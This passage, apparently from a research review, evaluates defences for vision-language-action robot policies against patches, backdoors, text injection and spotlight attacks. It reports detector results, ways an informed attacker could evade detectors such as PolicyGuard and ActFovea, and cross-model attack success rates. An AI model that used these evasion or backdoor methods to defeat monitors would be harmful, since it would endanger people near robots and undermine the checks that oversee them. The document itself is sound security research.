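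The model can score only a complete episode, but an alarm has to come before the episode ends. *PolicyGuard* therefore joins the steps so far to the endings of many recorded clean episodes, scores each combination and averages the middle half of the scores. It needs no access to the policy's parameters.

The detector's average AUROC was 0.856 for triggers in the image and 0.859 for triggers in an opponent's movements. Guo and Huang scored only the first four steps after a trigger because their backdoors usually needed at least seven steps to make the policy lose. This measures timely detection well, but false alarms are a bigger problem. In a test with a newer backdoor, the detector caught 75% to 80% of affected steps and flagged about 10% of clean ones, or about 20 false alarms in a 200-step episode.

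For the Breakout game, they also let an attacker optimise the trigger image to lower the detector's uncertainty. They trained a backdoored policy with this trigger and updated the detector, which then had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.869 for the ordinary trigger.

The defender moved last here, which would normally make the test too easy for them. With backdoors, the fair order is less clear, because the attacker has to plant the trigger before the policy reaches the defender, who can then fit a detector to the policy's clean behaviour. The result is somewhat reassuring for a defender who retrains the detector after delivery. But an attacker who expects this can train several detectors in advance and optimise the trigger against all of them. That would prevent the trigger from overfitting to the original detector, which Guo and Huang think happened here. They don't report how well the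 trigger evaded the original detector, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the defender stopped updating.

In two of the robot contests, the attacker tried a different attack, adding noise to the policy's normal actions until the uncertainty matched that of clean play, then training the policy to take these actions when it saw the trigger. When the attacker poisoned up to 40% of the training data, the policy never learned the backdoor. Above that, the backdoor worked, but the policy won fewer clean games and its uncertainty rose well above normal. The failure at lower rates is not evidence that the detector works, because the backdoor would have failed without it. The results at higher rates are better evidence, although they cover only one way of choosing inconspicuous actions.

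### Disturbances that don't respond to the defence

*ActFovea* reports much larger closed-loop tests, with 2,000 episodes for each combination of method and disturbance, but they include no informed attacker. A fixed script disturbs π0 in one of four ways, regardless of the defence. The table gives success rates for the three disturbances from which the robot can recover.

| Disturbance | Undefended (%) | With *ActFovea* (%) |
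|---|---|---|
| Checked pattern over part of the image | 49.3 | 90.3 |
| Images three frames late | 76.2 | 86.0 |
| Gradual drift in the actions | 83.1 | 90.1 |

The fourth disturbance freezes the camera image until the episode ends. *ActFovea* stopped the robot safely in all 2,000 episodes, after two more small actions on average. No defence could be expected to finish the task with this fault, so this is a good result.

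The 41-point gain on the checked pattern is the most impressive figure in the table, but it depends heavily on how the experimenters made the pattern. They blended a semi-transparent pattern into the image after a short clean period. To repair the image, *ActFovea* estimates the pattern *Q* and its opacity α by comparing the first affected frame with a clean one, then calculates

clean region = (observed region − α*Q*) / (1 − α).

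The formula for recovering the image reverses the same blending that the test applies. An opaque printed patch has an α of 1, so the formula would divide by zero, and the camera has recorded nothing behind the patch. An attacker who knows the defence could also show the patch from the first frame, which would leave no clean frame for comparison. Moving the patch could work too, since *ActFovea* accepts a pattern only when its position is stable.

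A simple baseline with no detector, which made the policy look at a new image more often, raised success under drift to 89.9%, almost the same as *ActFovea*'s 90.1%. It lowered success under the other two disturbances, so *ActFovea*'s advantage is that it picks a suitable response to each disturbance.

The next table compares seven defences on three things that a joint score for harm and false alarms needs.

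| Defence | Informed attacker | False alarms per rollout | Closed-loop harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and Li | Yes, on one policy and suite | No, only per frame (0.9% to 1.7%) | Yes |
| Xiong and colleagues | Yes, but often weaker than the static attack | No, only per observation (up to 5%) | Yes, as reward |
| Guo and Huang | Yes, but scored on an updated detector | No, only per step (about 10%) | No |
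| *ActFovea* | No | No | Yes |
| *RECLAIM* | No | Raises no alarms | Yes |
| *Detect and Suppress* | No | No, only per frame (0.4% to 0.7%) | Yes |
| *CertVLA* | A proof covers certified steps | Set to at most 50% | Yes |

No row has all three, so readers can't work out both the undetected harm rate under an informed attack and the corresponding false alarm rate for any of these defences. The false alarm column would be the easiest to fill in, since measuring false alarms requires only clean rollouts, as in *TMT*.

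### From one policy to another

Most of these tests use OpenVLA or π0. Attacks that work on one policy can be nearly useless on another. In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues ran published attacks on three VLA models under the same conditions. The table gives the attacks' average success rates over the four LIBERO suites.

| Attack | OpenVLA (%) | SpatialVLA (%) | π0-fast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPA (patch) | 94.2 | 43.6 | – |
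| TMA (patch that aims for chosen actions) | 100 | 54.7 | 24.8 |
| FreezeVLA (altered image that stops the arm) | 95.4 | 73.3 | 59.8 |
| RoboGCG (added text in the instruction) | 79.1 | 6.9 | 0 |
| BadVLA (backdoor with a patch as trigger) | 100 | 99.5 | 98.8 |

Only the backdoor works almost equally well on all three. Li and colleagues think OpenVLA is so vulnerable because of the simple way it divides actions into bins.

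The figures for UPA, TMA and BadVLA include tasks that the policy would have failed anyway, which matters most on the Long suite. UADA's failure rate on SpatialVLA was 83% on Long but averaged 25% on the other three suites. Versions of SpatialVLA that Li and colleagues trained for a different backdoor failed 77% to 86% of clean runs on Long, so UADA's patch may have caused few of the failures there.

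OpenVLA is in one way a hard test for a defence, because when a patch makes every rollout fail, the attacker can weaken it to avoid detection and still do plenty of harm. This makes the trade-off that Wang, Xu and Li found on OpenVLA more convincing than it would be on a sturdier policy. But an attack on a different policy may work through different features, and their detector checks only the features that make a square look like the robot. The adaptive attack therefore has to be rerun on each policy that the defenders make a claim about.

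### From simulation to a physical robot

None of the informed attacks in the studies by Wang, Xu and Li, by Xiong and colleagues, or by Guo and Huang was tested on a physical robot, but static attacks have been. Li and colleagues printed a TMA patch made in simulation and placed it in front of a real arm running π0-fast. The arm failed in 42.5% of 200 trials, compared with 24.8% in simulation, but the real tasks may have been harder. A version of π0-fast with a backdoor failed about 40% of its clean runs on the same arm, so the patch may have added very little to the failure rate.

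Because hardware trials are slow, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to predict how often a policy would fail when a robot's surroundings changed. They used an image-editing model to change one thing in photographs from normal runs, for example by adding a person or turning the light blue. They then measured how far the policy's internal features moved from normal. The predicted failure rate is the share of edited images beyond a threshold, which is set so that the share of normal images beyond it matches the policy's known failure rate of about 35%.

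More than 500 trials on a real arm tested the predictions, covering twelve changes and two policies. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. With about 20 trials per condition, chance alone would produce an average error of around 9 points at a success rate of 50%, so the first policy's predictions were about as accurate as the trials could show. The method also found, perhaps unexpectedly, that changing the table's height by a few centimetres lowered one policy's success from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close by made almost no difference.

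Failures found in simulation can also occur on real robots. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) used an automated search to change the shapes of objects until a simulated robot failed to handle them. Physical versions of these shapes lowered a real arm's success rate from 90% to as little as 22.5%, and further training on the shapes restored it to as much as 90%.

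Testers could use such predictions to choose which lighting, layouts and objects to test in their limited hardware trials, but the predictions can't replace trials against an attacker. Majumdar and colleagues' method assumes that unusual features mean failure, and attacks can break that assumption. The EDPA patch on π0 stood out clearly in the policy's features but did no harm on two suites, while an adaptive attacker looks for a patch that does harm and keeps the features normal.

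### Clean tests for the abilities a defence might damage

A defence can pass every attack test and still make the robot worse at its job. *AttackVLA* reports an extreme case. A defence called Safe Prompting, which adds a protective sentence to the instruction, cut a backdoor's success rate from 75% to zero, but the robot then failed every clean task.

Any clean test reveals that kind of damage, but *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) reports damage that the usual clean tests mostly miss. Its attack, FLARE, shines a coloured spotlight on the workspace. FLARE chooses six settings, including the light's colour, brightness, height and beam width, by running the robot many times and searching for the combination that pushes it furthest off course. The attacker needs no access to the policy's parameters and can't change the light during a run.

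The defence was to retrain the policy, SmolVLA, on images with randomly varied colour, brightness and sharpness. The table gives success rates over 500 simulated episodes per condition.

| Suite and policy | Normal light (%) | Random spotlight (%) | Optimised spotlight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, original | 81.2 | 15.4 | 0.0 |
| Spatial, retrained | 79.4 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| Object, original | 89.4 | 7.8 | 0.0 |
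| Object, retrained | 89.8 | 91.6 | 93.2 |
| Long, original | 58.4 | 22.4 | 0.0 |
| Long, retrained | 50.2 | 49.2 | 47.2 |

A random spotlight alone caused most of the original policy's drop in performance, which means much of the drop comes from ordinary fragility. Retraining seems to solve the problem with almost no loss of performance, apart from an eight-point drop on Long.

The retrained policy had largely stopped using colour. It still succeeded in up to 90.5% of runs when Watanabe and colleagues showed it only greyscale images. They also ran a test on a real arm, asking for either the red or the blue of two otherwise identical balls. Under normal light, the original SmolVLA succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials, while retraining with random colours gave at most 48.8%. A robot that handled the balls perfectly but couldn't tell the colours apart would succeed half the time, so the retrained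 policy may have been guessing.

Watanabe and colleagues fixed this by retraining SmolVLA with the same changes of brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness, but without changing the hue. Success on the two-ball task was 95.0% under normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. If they had tested only on LIBERO, they might have chosen the version trained with hue changes, because the difference between the two versions showed up on tasks in which colour alone identifies the right object.

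The blue side should therefore list what its defence hides, edits or trains the policy to ignore, and the testers should add clean tasks that depend on each item. *ActFovea* sometimes blurs the background and removes its colour, so one of its clean tasks should require the robot to read something there. Wang, Xu and Li tested their detector under changed lighting and backgrounds, and its AUROC stayed above 0.90. They also found that turning the camera by five degrees raises the suspicion score enough to separate most shifted images from normal ones. The higher score could be a useful warning that someone has knocked the camera, but hiding parts of the image won't correct the view. Their detector also flags a second robot arm in the picture as an attack, so its clean tasks should include a workspace shared by two robots.
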